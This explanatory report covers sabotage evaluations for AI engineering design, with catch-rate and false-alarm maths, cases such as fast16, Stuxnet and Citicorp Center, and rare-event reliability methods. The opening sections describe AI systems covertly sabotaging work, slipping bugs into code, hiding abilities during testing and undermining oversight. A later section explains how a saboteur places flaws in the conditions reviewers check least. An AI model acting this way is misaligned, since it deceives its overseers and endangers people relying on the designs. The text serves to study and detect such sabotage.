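# Sabotage evaluations for AI engineering design: flaws that appear only under rare loads or after long service

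## What is a sabotage evaluation, and which flaws does an ordinary test miss?

A sabotage evaluation is a test in which one party plants flaws in a piece of work, another party checks it, and an organiser counts how many of the flaws the checker finds. AI safety researchers use the method because companies increasingly give technical work to AI systems, and a system with its own aims could damage that work while appearing to cooperate. In engineering design, the work consists of drawings, calculations and test results, and sabotage may cause a part to break ten years after it was approved.

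The saboteur is the person or AI system that plants the flaws, and the reviewer is the person, AI system or team that checks the design. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) shows how these roles work in practice, though its material was AI research and not hardware. The organisers picked ten research questions. One human expert investigated each question honestly and then again while trying to reach a wrong headline conclusion, which produced ten sound records and twelve sabotaged ones. Twenty-five reviewers examined the records one at a time without knowing which were sabotaged. They had 90 minutes to say how likely sabotage was and to name up to five specific causes. The organisers then marked the answers against the saboteur's own description of what had happened.

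Such a game measures the catch rate, which is the share of planted flaws that reviewers identify, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound designs that they wrongly flag. Both rates are needed, because a reviewer who flags every design will miss no flawed ones. Shenoy and colleagues could show the trade-off because they had sound records for comparison. When they counted a stated probability of sabotage of 54% or more as an alarm, reviewers raised one in 51% of the audits of sabotaged records and 31% of the audits of sound ones. At a threshold of 30%, the figures rose to 82% and 73%. Reviewers found it much harder to identify a flaw than to suspect one, and fully identified a planted flaw in only 17% of their opportunities to do so. For an engineering design, identifying the flaw matters most, because someone has to repair the part.

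A high catch rate is hard to interpret unless the test also includes cases without flaws as controls. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and the best AI system found 71 of them. But it made 512 comments in all, and Litvak did not measure how many of the others were mistaken, so the result doesn't show whether the system was good at recognizing errors or found them by commenting on so much. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) included controls in their test of Anthropic's methods for auditing its AI models. A human working with an automated auditing agent identified three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage, and flagged neither of two benign ones. But with only two controls, a reviewer who wrongly flags a third of all sound cases would still clear both more than 40% of the time.

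The method took shape in October 2024 with *Sabotage evaluations for frontier models* from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. It described four tests of whether a model could steer people towards bad decisions, slip bugs into code, hide abilities during testing, and undermine the oversight of other models. In the code test, an attacking model won only if several consequential bugs stayed in the codebase for a simulated two weeks without arousing suspicion. It won about 10% of games against Claude 3 Opus as defender and about 1% against the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Those models are long out of date, but the rule for winning is still good because it excludes harmless flaws and those a reviewer spots at once. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, has examined the separate question of whether a model would sabotage anything of its own accord, using 297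 scenarios in which models acted as research agents.

### A bracket and its margin

When a metal bracket holds a pump to a wall, the pump's weight and vibration are loads on the bracket. The load effect is what those loads do to the bracket, such as the force passing through it or the stress at its most strained point. Resistance is the largest load effect the bracket can bear before it fails. In NASA's *Strength and Life Assessment Requirements for Liquid Fueled Space Propulsion System Engines* (2025), failure includes rupture, collapse, excessive deformation and any other inability to function as designed.

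Engineers check the bracket against a list of load cases, each a specified combination of forces, temperatures and supports. For each case they may run a finite-element simulation, which divides the bracket into many small pieces, calculates how each piece deforms under the forces from its neighbours, and maps the stress over the whole part. The simulation covers only the load cases that somebody has entered.

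The nominal case is the set of loads, temperatures and durations that engineers routinely check, and the safety factor is resistance divided by the load effect in that case. Standards use "safety factor" a little differently, to mean a minimum multiplier. NASA's *Structural Design and Test Factors of Safety for Spaceflight Hardware* (2022) requires metal structures to withstand at least 1.4 times the limit load without rupture, where the limit load is the greatest load expected over the whole service life. Design life is the service time, or the number of load cycles, that the bracket should survive. The European Commission's *Major Concepts of the EN Eurocodes*, a summary of the European building standards, defines it as the period of intended use with ordinary maintenance and no major repair. Designers need that period to choose wind and earthquake loads and to allow for ageing.

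A single expression ties these terms together:

g(x, t) = R(t) − S(x)

Here R(t) is the resistance at time t, S(x) is the load effect in condition x, and g is the margin. The bracket holds while g is above zero. The boundary where g equals zero is the limit state. Research on ageing structures uses the same comparison. For example, *A framework for quantifying the value of vibration-based structural health monitoring* (2022) treats both resistance and load effect as uncertain. Fixed numbers are enough here.

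A latent flaw leaves the margin positive in the nominal case but makes it negative under a rare load or early in the service life, where a sound version of the same design would have held. The flaw may lower R, or raise S by concentrating stress, or make R fall faster. A revealing condition is a load, duration or environment that separates the two versions:

g(flawed) ≤ 0 < g(sound)

As a toy example, suppose the pump normally puts 10 kilonewtons (kN) on the bracket, which under the specification must also survive a rare 17 kN shock. The sound bracket can withstand 25 kN and the flawed one 15 kN.

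| Load applied (toy numbers) | Margin, sound bracket | Margin, flawed bracket | Result of a pass/fail test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kN, nominal load | +15 kN | +5 kN | both pass |
| 14 kN, nominal load times 1.4 | +11 kN | +1 kN | both pass |
| 17 kN, rare shock | +8 kN | −2 kN | only the flawed bracket fails |
| 27 kN, beyond the specification | −2 kN | −12 kN | both fail |

A test can distinguish the two only if its load is at least 15 kN and below 25 kN. Both survive lighter loads and both break under heavier ones, so a test isn't informative just because it is severe.

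The second row also shows that a safety factor can fail to expose a flaw when engineers apply it to the wrong load, as they did here. If they had used the 17 kN shock as the limit load, a test at 1.4 times that load would have reached 23.8 kN and broken the flawed bracket. NASA's standard requires well-defined limit loads for its factors to apply, but it doesn't cover how to determine those loads.

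A measurement can expose the flaw without a shock load. If a technician pulls the flawed bracket until it breaks, the gauge reads 15 kN, short of the 23.8 kN that the specification implies. A simulation of the nominal case can also expose it if the reviewer checks the remaining margin as well as the pass result. Both methods require the reviewer to know what the margin should be. In a real review there is no sound bracket for comparison, so the reviewer has to get the expected figure from the requirements or an independent calculation.

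### Extreme events, cycles and slow degradation

In the toy example, the flawed bracket is weak from its first day and holds only because the shock has not happened. Failure in an extreme event is the easiest kind to express with the margin, because time does not affect it and finding it depends only on which x the reviewer tries.

Each vibration of the pump does a little irreversible damage, which engineers call fatigue, so R(t) falls as cycles accumulate. Two new brackets might both resist 25 kN, though one has slightly higher stress at a critical point. After five years of vibration (again a toy figure), a crack has cut the flawed bracket's resistance to 9 kN, and the ordinary 10 kN load breaks it, while the sound one lasts its full twenty years. Pulling the brackets apart when new would have shown no difference. A reviewer can foresee the reduced margin at year five only by measuring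 or calculating the stress and working out the bracket's life from it. NASA accordingly assesses the life of engine parts separately from their strength, and adds a fatigue analysis factor because small changes in stress produce large changes in life. *Eurocode 9*, the European standard for aluminium structures, likewise treats fatigue fracture as a separate limit state. Strength tests can't replace a fatigue assessment because, according to NASA, they are normally static and few cycles accumulate.

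A part can degrade slowly without any load cycles, in which case R(t) depends on time and environment. Corrosion thins a bracket that never moves, a plastic part grows brittle, and metal under steady load at high temperature gradually stretches, which engineers call creep. NASA warns that the strength values for glass in the literature "can be misleading", because moisture helps existing cracks to grow under load, and whether a window holds depends on stress, time, moisture and the flaws already in it. A test that compresses twenty years of vibration into a few weeks would wear out a part prone to fatigue but could leave one prone to corrosion almost undamaged.

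Real designs combine flaws that appear under rare loads with flaws that appear after long service. Suppose the toy bracket can carry 25 kN when new, but corrosion reduces this to 16 kN by year twelve. A new bracket survives the 17 kN shock and an old one carries the daily 10 kN load, so a reviewer who checks the shock and the ageing separately finds nothing wrong, even though an old bracket would fail in a shock. *Sequential Bayesian diagnosis and prognosis of structural deterioration from measured structural responses (2026)* gives a method for this sort of combination. The method removes the failed braces from a computer model of a structure, raises the horizontal load until the model collapses, and compares the resulting resistance with the largest load of the year.

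The formula leaves out two effects. Heat can weaken a material as well as stress it, so resistance can depend on x as well as t. Damage depends on the loads a part has already carried as well as on time. To include both effects, an evaluator can write resistance as R(x, t) and specify the load history. The test for a revealing condition stays the same.

### Where the definition is hard to apply

An honest mistake can produce the same flawed bracket as sabotage. If a tired engineer misreads a table and the part resists 15 kN instead of 25 kN, it has the same margin and the same latent flaw as a sabotaged one. A reviewer who finds the weak point therefore hasn't shown that it was deliberate, a limit that Shenoy and colleagues also acknowledge. The safety factor isn't meant to absorb such mistakes. *Space engineering structural factors of safety for spaceflight hardware*, from the British standards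 body BSI, describes the factors as covering load probability and uncertainty in materials and manufacturing, "but not a lack of engineering effort". Honest mistakes also complicate scoring. If a supposedly sound control contains one, a reviewer who correctly flags it is scored as raising a false alarm, so the organisers need to check their controls as carefully as their planted flaws.

Every bracket breaks at some load, and design codes allow for that. The European Commission lists four factors that should determine the chosen level of reliability: how a failure could happen, the resulting loss of life and money, public aversion to failure, and the expense of reducing the risk further. A 27 kN shock that destroys the toy bracket is part of this accepted risk, which is expressed as a probability of failure. The failure does not indicate a latent flaw, because the sound version breaks under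 the same shock.

The same logic applies to wear-out over time. A bracket with a design life of twenty years that cracks in year thirty has met its requirement, and one that needs a new coating every five years is sound if the maintenance plan provides for it. But *Reliability background of the Eurocodes*, a report from the JRC, the Commission's research centre, defines reliability as the ability to meet requirements throughout the service life for which the structure was designed, so a crack in year five counts as a failure however well the part performed on delivery. Standards often also require reserve life, through a multiplier on the expected number of cycles. A flaw might use up that reserve while the part still reaches year twenty, in which case the part breaches the standard without failing. Organisers can reasonably count this as a planted flaw or not, provided they decide before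 the reviewers start.

Some latent flaws are easy to see in the drawing. A bracket may have a section too thin for the shock load, and a reviewer who knows brackets may object at a glance, without thinking of any load case. The flaw is still latent because nominal tests don't reveal it. An evaluation that includes such cases tests how well the reviewer reads drawings as well as how well they foresee failures, so the organisers should record how the reviewer reached each finding.

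### Why intent changes the odds

A weakened part has the same margin whether the weakness is deliberate or accidental, but intent affects which conditions expose it. Honest errors come from unit mistakes, misread tables and forgotten cases, so they are scattered across conditions with little regard to what reviewers check. Some affect the nominal case, where the first test exposes them. A saboteur can choose the conditions that reviewers check least. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that ten conditions could break a part and reviewers check eight. Evenly scattered errors would fall in a checked condition eight times in ten, while a saboteur who knows the reviewers' list could put every flaw in the other two conditions.

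Review removes honest errors from the conditions it covers, so those that reach service are also concentrated in the conditions it leaves out. This is a good reason to look for latent flaws even where nobody suspects sabotage. But a much larger share of a saboteur's flaws survives review, so a catch rate measured on accidental errors would overstate how well the reviewer catches sabotage.

How far a saboteur can exploit the choice depends on how well they can predict what reviewers will miss. The expert in the game run by Shenoy and colleagues rated each attack for ease of detection, and the ratings correlated moderately with how well human reviewers did (0.53, where 1 would be perfect agreement). No reviewer identified anything in the two attacks rated hardest to find, though two attacks are too few to support a conclusion. Litvak's experiment suggests that reviewers are likely to miss omissions.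 Seven of the 100 planted errors went undetected by every AI system, and in all seven, text had been removed without anything false replacing it. That experiment used psychology papers, which are very different from bracket designs, but a load case that nobody ran is also an omission. Every number in the file may be correct, so the reviewer has to think of the missing condition unprompted.

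## What do known cases of delayed or conditional failure show?

Fast16 is malware from about 2005 that altered the results of engineering simulations. It is probably the clearest known example of sabotage that takes effect only under a rare condition. It became public only in April 2026, when the security company SentinelOne described it in *fast16* (2026). Once inside an organisation, it spread from computer to computer, and where it found certain calculation programs, it changed some of the numbers they produced. SentinelOne searched old software for programs that fitted the malware's targeting rules. The strongest matches were three packages that engineers used in the mid-2000s for crash tests, structural analysis and environmental modelling.

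*Fast16* (2026), by Symantec, a second security company, confirmed that one of the three packages, LS-DYNA, was a target and identified another, AUTODYN. Engineers use both to simulate car crashes and explosions. The tampering began only in full-scale explosion simulations, and only once the simulated material exceeded a density of 30 grams per cubic centimetre. Osmium, the densest metal, has a density of about 22.6 at ordinary pressure, so everyday work would never have reached the threshold, and an engineer who tested the software on a familiar crash problem would have found nothing wrong. Symantec concludes that the attackers wanted to disrupt nuclear weapons research.

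Fast16 corrupted the check and left the design alone, whereas in the toy example the bracket itself was weak. Suppose, again with toy numbers, that a simulator reports the correct load effect up to 15 kN but only half of it above that. A reviewer who simulates the rare 17 kN shock will read a load effect of 8.5 kN. Because the flawed bracket resists 15 kN, it will appear to have a margin of 6.5 kN when its true margin is −2 kN, and the reviewer will pass it despite testing the right condition. Exposing a corrupted tool requires running it in the rare range and comparing the result with a trustworthy one.

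SentinelOne likewise says that users would have exposed the sabotage if they had repeated the calculation on a separate system. But fast16 copied itself across the network, so a second computer in the same building might well have given the same wrong answer. A recalculation helps only as far as it is independent. A different program on an isolated computer would have been a better check, since the malware recognised only particular versions of particular programs.

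Users may still have noticed something. Symantec points out that the malware changed single output values and left related ones alone, so an expert might have seen that the results were inconsistent. It also notes, as anecdotal evidence, that the attackers seem to have added support for an older version of the simulation software after covering a newer one, possibly because users had gone back to the older version when the newer one behaved oddly. If so, the users suspected the software but not sabotage, and going back to the older version did not help them for long. This is speculation based on the order of some rules in a file, and nobody has published an account from the users' side. It is also unclear whether the false results ever led to a bad design.

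Malware researchers at SentinelOne exposed fast16 by accident while searching old collections for early malware built around a particular scripting language. The evidence had been available for years to anyone who knew why it mattered. Somebody had uploaded the main file to VirusTotal, a public scanning service, nearly ten years earlier, but in 2026 only one of the service's scanning engines flagged it, with limited confidence. The name "fast16" had also appeared in a 2017 leak of files from the US National Security Agency.

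### A propeller and a centrifuge that wear out early

The physical consequences of fast16 are unknown, but in *dr0wned*, Belikovetsky, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2016) followed an act of sabotage through to a broken machine. They played an attacker who alters the design file of a drone propeller before the drone's owner 3D-prints it. They considered two ways a part could fail early. It could be too weak for its normal operating range, or it could fatigue faster than the owner expects. Their propeller had to fit the drone, look normal, and break either in a fast climb or after a short time in use.

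The researchers first tested propellers indoors on a drone taped to a table, fitting one original and one altered propeller each time. An original ran at more than 15,000 revolutions per minute (rpm) for over five minutes. One of the altered propellers broke at 10,457 rpm after about ten seconds. Outdoors, a drone with four original propellers flew normally for more than five minutes. After the researchers replaced one of the four with a sabotaged propeller, the drone made three rapid climbs without trouble. The sabotaged propeller broke on the fourth climb, 1 minute and 43 seconds into the flight. The fall from a considerable height destroyed the drone's camera and one motor.

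A series of hard climbs exposed the flaw in the *dr0wned* propeller. The researchers considered only a simple visual inspection as the owner's check. Running the new propeller at full speed on a bench for five minutes would probably have broken it safely, since the original design survived such a run and the sabotaged one lasted less than two minutes in the air. *dr0wned* therefore shows that a flaw can go undetected through a visual inspection and a short flight, but not that it could pass the proof tests and scans that a manufacturer of safety-critical parts would use.

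The sample is also very small. The researchers printed a propeller for each altered design and described a single flight with a sabotaged one, so the variation in time to failure between copies is unknown. Printed plastic parts do vary, and a few original propellers that survived five minutes are weak evidence about how another copy would perform. A single flight is also not enough to establish why the propeller broke when it did. The first three climbs may have damaged it, which would mean that this was fatigue and R(t) was falling. Or the fourth climb may have been the hardest, so that the load effect exceeded a resistance that may hardly have changed. Testing these explanations would require putting several copies through identical climbs and measuring how much strength remained after each climb.

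Stuxnet, by contrast, caused early wear in machines that were already in service. It attacked the gas centrifuges that Iran used to enrich uranium at Natanz, which had fragile, fast-spinning rotors. Langner's *To kill a centrifuge*, which combines an analysis of the malware's code with information about the plant, describes two versions. The earlier one raised the pressure in the centrifuges, and the later one changed their speed. Both put extra stress on the rotors from time to time, while readings in the control room looked normal.

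According to Langner, the Stuxnet attackers wanted to shorten the centrifuges' lives and baffle the engineers. The code for the pressure attack monitored the centrifuges closely, apparently to stop before a catastrophe, because the engineers could fairly easily have found the cause if hundreds of machines had suddenly failed. In the summer of 2010 Iran had about 4,000 centrifuges running and another 5,000 in stock, and Langner doubts that destroying every running machine would have delayed the programme by more than the two years he attributes to Stuxnet.

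A design review could not have caught any of this, because the malware acted during operation. It raised S, which made R fall faster than it should have and used up whatever margin the designers had provided. The revealing condition was repeated operation under this added stress, and the symptom was a higher rate of breakage. But these centrifuges often broke anyway. As a toy example, if 100 of a plant's 1,000 machines break in a normal year and the breakages are independent, chance alone will typically move the yearly total by about 10 in either direction (roughly the square root of 100). Ten extra breakages would be hard to distinguish from that variation, while a hundred would be unmistakable to anyone who knew the normal rate, though the count would not identify the cause.

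The figures from Natanz also leave doubt about whether sabotage caused the failures. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) thought this was more than the machines' poor record would explain, and that Stuxnet could have been responsible. Langner is more cautious about the malware's effect than about its intended purpose. He says outsiders don't know how many controllers it infected, and the problems that inspectors reported in 2009 could have had another cause.

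As with fast16, the discovery came from people who study software. An early sample reached VirusTotal in 2007, but no antivirus company understood it at the time. VirusBlokAda, a little-known Belarusian antivirus company, found the later version in 2010. That version spread more aggressively and was much easier to recognise as malicious. Langner thinks plant staff could have detected the later version by ear, because the noise changes noticeably when a whole group of centrifuges slows almost to a stop and speeds up again. To notice this, they would have had to take off their ear protection in the centrifuge hall and have some reason to listen.

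### A tower and an airliner with accidental faults

The most famous weakness of the Citicorp Center, a 59-storey tower in Manhattan that opened in the 1970s, was unintentional, and later analysts doubt that it was as serious as the tower's own engineer believed. The tower stands on columns at the middle of its sides because a church occupied one corner of the site. New York's building code required engineers to check winds that blow squarely against a face. AIA Trust's *LeMessurier Stands Tall* (2016) explains that these are also the worst winds for an ordinary tower with columns at its corners. In 1978 Diane Hartley, an engineering student at Princeton, obtained the plans and calculations for her thesis and worked out the forces herself. She found significantly higher stresses under quartering winds, which strike a corner and push on two faces at once.

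A student's question led William LeMessurier, the chief structural engineer, to redo his calculations. (By AIA Trust's account, Hartley spoke to a junior engineer at his firm, while *Blown Away*, from the US standards institute NIST, says the student called LeMessurier himself.) According to *City Perils*, a copy of the 1995 *New Yorker* article by Joe Morgenstern that broke the story, he found that a quartering wind raised the strain by 40% in four of the eight diagonal braces in each tier. The braces would normally have had enough reserve strength to absorb that, but LeMessurier could no longer count on it because he had learned a few weeks earlier that the builders had changed how they joined the braces. Workers strengthened the braces at night and in secret while the offices stayed in use by day. On 1 September 1978, before the repairs were finished, Hurricane Ella approached the city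 and then turned away.

Simple arithmetic shows where the alarming numbers may have come from. Let F be the force that a face wind puts into a brace. If a wind of the same total strength arrives at 45 degrees, an engineer can split it into two equal parts, each with 1/√2 or about 0.71 of the original force. A brace that feels both parts then carries

0.71F + 0.71F ≈ 1.41F

which is close to the 40% increase in the article. Duthinh, in *Modern reassessment of the Citicorp building design wind loads*, describes a more severe version from a lecture that LeMessurier gave in 1995. There the engineer appears to have applied something close to a full face wind to both sides at once, so that some braces carried 2F and in others the two forces cancelled out.

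Both calculations treat the wind as a steady push that peaks on two faces at once. Real wind fluctuates, and the peaks do not coincide. Park, Duthinh and colleagues (2019), in *Wind Effects on a Tall Building with Square Cross-Section*, accounted for this in a tower of similar shape. They took wind-tunnel pressures recorded at hundreds of points, 1,000 times a second, and calculated the forces in the structure at every step. Peak forces in the legs were 20–30% lower under corner winds than under face winds, and the braces showed a similar reduction. NIST's article concludes that a tower safe against face winds would also have been safe against corner winds, and that the strengthening would have been unnecessary.

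Park and colleagues did not have the original wind-tunnel data or a complete set of blueprints. They chose the sizes of the structural members themselves, and their model stood in open terrain with no neighbouring buildings. Duthinh later obtained data from the 1975 tests, which included the buildings within 610 metres. Those data also showed that face winds did more to tip the building over than diagonal winds, which resolves the concern about neighbouring buildings, at least for the building as a whole. NIST's conclusion is still conditional, because a comparison between wind directions can't establish that the joints, as built, were strong enough for a face wind. Duthinh also notes that the feared doubling was the major reason for the repairs but not the only one. The reassessments therefore make it doubtful that the diagonal wind was a revealing condition, but they are less informative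 about whether the braces needed work.

This would be an awkward case to use in a sabotage evaluation, because a reviewer who flagged the quartering wind would be credited with finding a real flaw if the organisers relied on the 1978 calculations, but marked down for a false alarm if they relied on the 2019 ones.

There is much less room for dispute about the fault in the Boeing 787, which the FAA, the US aviation regulator, described in a directive in the Federal Register (2015). Each of the aircraft's generator control units contained a software counter that overflowed after 248 days of continuous power, putting the unit into a failsafe mode. If the four main units had started at the same time, they would all shut down at the same time, and the aircraft would lose all alternating-current power, regardless of the phase of flight. The FAA warned that this could lead to loss of control of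 the aircraft.

The FAA did not explain the figure of 248 days, but it matches a common kind of computer counter that runs out at 2³¹. If such a counter advances every hundredth of a second, it lasts for

2³¹ ÷ (100 × 86,400 seconds per day) ≈ 248.6 days.

A unit on the 787 works as well on day 247 as on the first day, so an inspector looking for wear would find none. A heavier electrical load would not make it fail sooner. Having four units gave no protection, because all four had the same fault. Switching the power off resets the clock, so an aircraft could pass any number of flight tests and spend years in ordinary service without coming close to the continuous running time that triggers the failure. The fault came to light only after the 787 had been certified and was carrying passengers.

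Boeing found the fault in laboratory testing, and the directive mentions no occurrence in flight. It does not state whether the laboratory kept the units powered for 248 days or advanced the counter artificially. Advancing the counter would be much quicker, but someone would first have to suspect it. As a temporary remedy, the FAA required operators to switch off the power at least every 120 days. An aircraft that missed one shutdown would still reach the next by day 240, just before the 248-day limit. A later rule, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018), required new software for the control units and covered 55 aircraft on the US register.

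None of these five cases involved an AI designer, so they show how such flaws behave but give little evidence of how likely an AI system is to produce them. They also can't be used to estimate what share of such flaws get caught. All five are known because somebody eventually noticed something, and there is no count of the flaws that nobody has noticed or that a reviewer corrected before anyone outside the firm heard of them.

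| Case | Revealing condition | Checks it passed | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| fast16 (deliberate) | Full-scale simulated explosion past 30 g/cm³, compared with a clean calculation | Ordinary simulation runs; nearly all antivirus scans | Malware researchers, about twenty years later |
| dr0wned propeller (deliberate, experimental) | Repeated rapid climbs | Visual inspection; three climbs | Breakage on the fourth climb |
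| Stuxnet (deliberate) | Repeated operation under added stress | Control-room readings | An antivirus company, in 2010 |
| Citicorp Center (accidental) | Strong diagonal wind, though later studies dispute this | The face-wind cases in the city code | A student's question and the engineer's recalculation |
| Boeing 787 (accidental) | 248 days of continuous power | Certification and ordinary service | Boeing's laboratory testing |

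## How is the chance of failure under a rare load calculated?

The wind that worried the Citicorp Center's engineer had to be strong as well as diagonal, and a stress calculation gives no indication of how often such a wind blows. Engineers describe this with the return period, which is the average time between events at least as severe as a given one. In any one year there is a 1-in-500 chance of a wind at least as strong as the 500-year wind. If that chance stays constant and the years are independent, the chance of going n years without a T-year event is (1 − 1/T)ⁿ. The chance of meeting at least one is therefore

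1 − (1 − 1/T)ⁿ

A structure with a design life of 50 years has a 9.5% chance of experiencing a 500-year event and a 64% chance of a 50-year event. So a reviewer who checks it only against the 50-year load will probably miss the worst load it experiences.

Few load records are long enough to contain a 500-year event, so engineers have to extrapolate. One common method takes the largest load from each year and fits an extreme-value distribution to these maxima. The choice has a theoretical basis, because the largest of many independent values tends towards this family of curves, much as averages tend towards the bell curve. The chance that a year's largest load stays below x is

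exp(−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ))

where μ sets the position of the curve, σ its spread and ξ the shape of its upper tail. A negative ξ means that loads have an upper limit, and a positive one that very large loads are more common. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes exp(−exp(−(x − μ)/σ)), the Gumbel distribution. Some engineers instead fit a related curve to every load above a high threshold. This gets more data out of the same record, but somebody has to choose the threshold.

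The tail is uncertain because data from ordinary years contain little information about ξ. An estimate of ξ from fifty yearly maxima is typically uncertain by about 0.1 in either direction. As a toy example, suppose the yearly maximum loads on a bracket have μ = 15 kN and σ = 7.8 kN.

| Shape ξ (toy numbers) | 10-year load | 500-year load |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 31 kN | 51 kN |
| 0 | 33 kN | 63 kN |
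| +0.1 | 35 kN | 82 kN |

The three curves give almost the same value for the 10-year load, which a 50-year record should contain several times. Their values for the 500-year load differ by 31 kN, and the record gives little reason to prefer one of them. The real uncertainty may be larger, since the formula assumes that the biggest loads come from the same process as the ordinary ones. For example, the biggest wind loads may come from hurricanes, and a 50-year wind record may not include one.

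### A sound bracket and a weakened one

Under the middle curve in the table, the largest load in a 50-year life averages 50 kN, with a standard deviation of 10 kN. The arithmetic is much easier if we replace the Gumbel curve with a normal distribution (a bell curve) that has the same average and standard deviation. A later calculation will show that this substitution introduces a large error, but it is good enough for comparing methods.

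Resistance also varies, because no two copies of a part are identical. In this example, it is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 8 kN and a mean of 100 kN for the sound bracket or 88 kN for the flawed one. All these numbers are illustrative. A routine check at the average load of 50 kN gives safety factors of 2.0 and 1.76, so both designs would pass a required factor of 1.4.

The margin g = R − S is the difference between two independent normal variables, so it is also normal. For the sound bracket, its average is 100 − 50 = 50 kN and its standard deviation is √(10² + 8²) ≈ 12.8 kN. The bracket fails if the margin falls below zero, which is 50 ÷ 12.8 = 3.90 standard deviations below the average. The probability of this is about 4.7 in 100,000. For the flawed bracket, zero is 38 ÷ 12.8 = 2.97 standard deviations below the average and the failure probability is about 150 in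 100,000, so reducing the resistance by 12% makes failure 32 times as likely.

Engineers call this distance the reliability index, written β. *Automating structural reliability analysis with a multi-agent large language model framework* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the European target as β = 3.8 over 50 years for structures whose failure would have moderate consequences. The sound toy bracket barely meets that target and the flawed one clearly misses it, although their safety factors look similar.

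Much of the risk comes from heavy loads on unusually weak copies of the bracket. If a reviewer fixed the flawed bracket's resistance at 88 kN and varied only the load, the calculated failure probability would be 7 in 100,000, about a twentieth of the true figure.

### Counting failures in random runs

For most real designs, no one can work out the margin on paper. Plain Monte Carlo simulation uses repeated random trials instead. A computer draws a random load and a random resistance, checks whether the design fails, and repeats the process N times. The estimated failure probability is the number of failures divided by N.

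A reviewer might use this as a screening test and reject any design that fails at least once in 1,000 runs. The chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − P)^1,000, where P is the probability of failure in a single run. That chance is 78% for the flawed bracket and 5% for the sound one. With 100 runs, the test would reject the flawed bracket only 14% of the time. With 10,000, it would almost always reject the flawed bracket, but it would also reject the sound one 38% of the time, because even a sound design has a small chance of failing in each run.

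A better rule is to make 5,000 runs and reject the design if two or more fail. This gives a catch rate of 99.5% and a false-alarm rate of 2.4%. The catch rate depends on the size of the flaw. If the flaw lowered the average resistance to 96 kN instead of 88 kN, the same rule would catch it only about 20% of the time.

Estimating the failure probability accurately takes far more runs than screening. Each run contributes 1 if the design fails and 0 if it doesn't, and such a number has a variance of P(1 − P). Averaging N independent runs divides the variance by N. Taking the square root and dividing by P gives the relative error:

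δ = √((1 − P) / (N × P))

When failure is rare, the relative error of the estimate is close to one over the square root of the expected number of failures, so a 10% relative error requires about 100 failures. For the sound bracket, that takes about 2.1 million runs. If one run took a minute, they would take four years on one machine. Zuev (2015), in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*, gives a similar example in which a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 requires a million runs.

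The formula includes neither the number of uncertain variables nor the shape of the region where failures happen. In *Rare Event Simulation*, Beck and Zuev (2015) regard this robustness as the method's main strength. Plain Monte Carlo usually takes too much computation for routine use when each run is a finite-element simulation, but Zuev notes that engineers often use it to check faster methods.

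### Three ways to need fewer runs

The first-order reliability method, or FORM, looks for the most likely way to fail. It starts by measuring every variable in standard deviations from its average. For the sound bracket, let u be how far the load is above 50 kN and v how far the resistance is below 100 kN, both in standard deviations. The bracket then fails when

10u + 8v ≥ 50

On a graph of u against v, average conditions lie at the origin and the limit state is a straight line. Conditions become less likely with distance from the origin, at the same rate in every direction. The most likely failure is therefore at the point on the line nearest to the origin, which engineers call the design point. Its distance from the origin is 50 ÷ √(10² + 8²) = 3.90, which is the same as the reliability index. At that point the load is 3.05 standard deviations above its mean and the resistance is 2.44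 below its mean, so both equal about 80.5 kN. For the flawed bracket, the two are equal at about 73.2 kN at the design point.

In a real problem the boundary is curved, and each simulator run tests only one condition. A FORM program starts from a guess, changes each variable slightly to measure the effect on the margin, and treats the boundary as flat. It then moves to the nearest point on that flat boundary and repeats until the answer stops changing. The second-order version, SORM, also accounts for the boundary's curvature at the design point.

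FORM needs only a few runs for the toy bracket, and the result is exact because the boundary is straight. When the boundary is not straight, FORM has an error that extra runs don't reduce. It also becomes impractical when there are very many variables. Beck and Zuev rule it out for the failure of structures under earthquake shaking, where the random force at each time step is a separate variable.

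Importance sampling still relies on random runs, but it draws them from a region where failures are common and corrects for having done so. If p(x) is the true probability density of a condition and q(x) is the density that the computer samples from, every failure counts as

w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

instead of 1. The estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of runs. For the sound bracket, the computer could draw loads and resistances around the design point, both averaging 80.5 kN, with their original spreads. About half of the runs would fail. A failure exactly at the design point would count as about 1/2,000 of a failure, because the shifted sampling produces that condition about 2,000 times too often.

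With this choice, 440 runs after the initial search give a 10% relative error. Beck and Zuev show that the ideal sampling density is the original one restricted to conditions that cause failure. Every weight would then equal the failure probability, and one run would be enough. But nobody can use that density, because writing it down requires already knowing the failure probability. In practice, the analyst always has to guess where the failures are, and a poor guess may produce no failures, or a few with weights so large that they dominate the estimate.

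Subset simulation reaches the failure region in stages. Siu-Kui Au and James Beck introduced it in *Estimation of Small Failure Probabilities in High Dimensions by Subset Simulation* (2001) and tested it on a simple oscillator under random forcing and a five-storey building in an uncertain earthquake. The method expresses one small probability as a product of larger ones. A computer makes, say, 1,000 ordinary random runs and keeps the tenth with the smallest margins. For the sound toy bracket, these 100 runs have margins below roughly 34 kN.

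Next, the computer refills the sample to 1,000. From each surviving condition it takes small random steps, rejecting any step that would bring the margin back above 34 kN, so the new sample represents what happens within the worst tenth. The worst tenth of these have margins below about 20 kN, and further rounds lower the threshold to about 10 kN and then 2 kN. Within this last group, around 47% of conditions cause failure. The overall estimate is

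0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.47 = 4.7 in 100,000

No step requires sampling an event rarer than one in ten. Zuev used 9,100 runs to estimate a failure probability whose true value was 1 in 10 billion, and got 1.58 in 10 billion. Plain Monte Carlo with the same number of runs would almost certainly have given an estimate of zero.

Subset simulation needs more runs when successive samples are similar. Estimating the sound bracket's chance of failure with a 10% error would take about 17,000 runs if all the samples were independent. *Branching Subset Simulation* (Kinnear and DiazDelaO, 2022) gives the correction for samples that resemble their predecessors. If that resemblance triples the variance in each later stage, an assumption made here for illustration, the number of runs rises to 43,000.

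| Method (toy brackets, 10% relative error) | Runs, sound | Runs, flawed | Main requirement |
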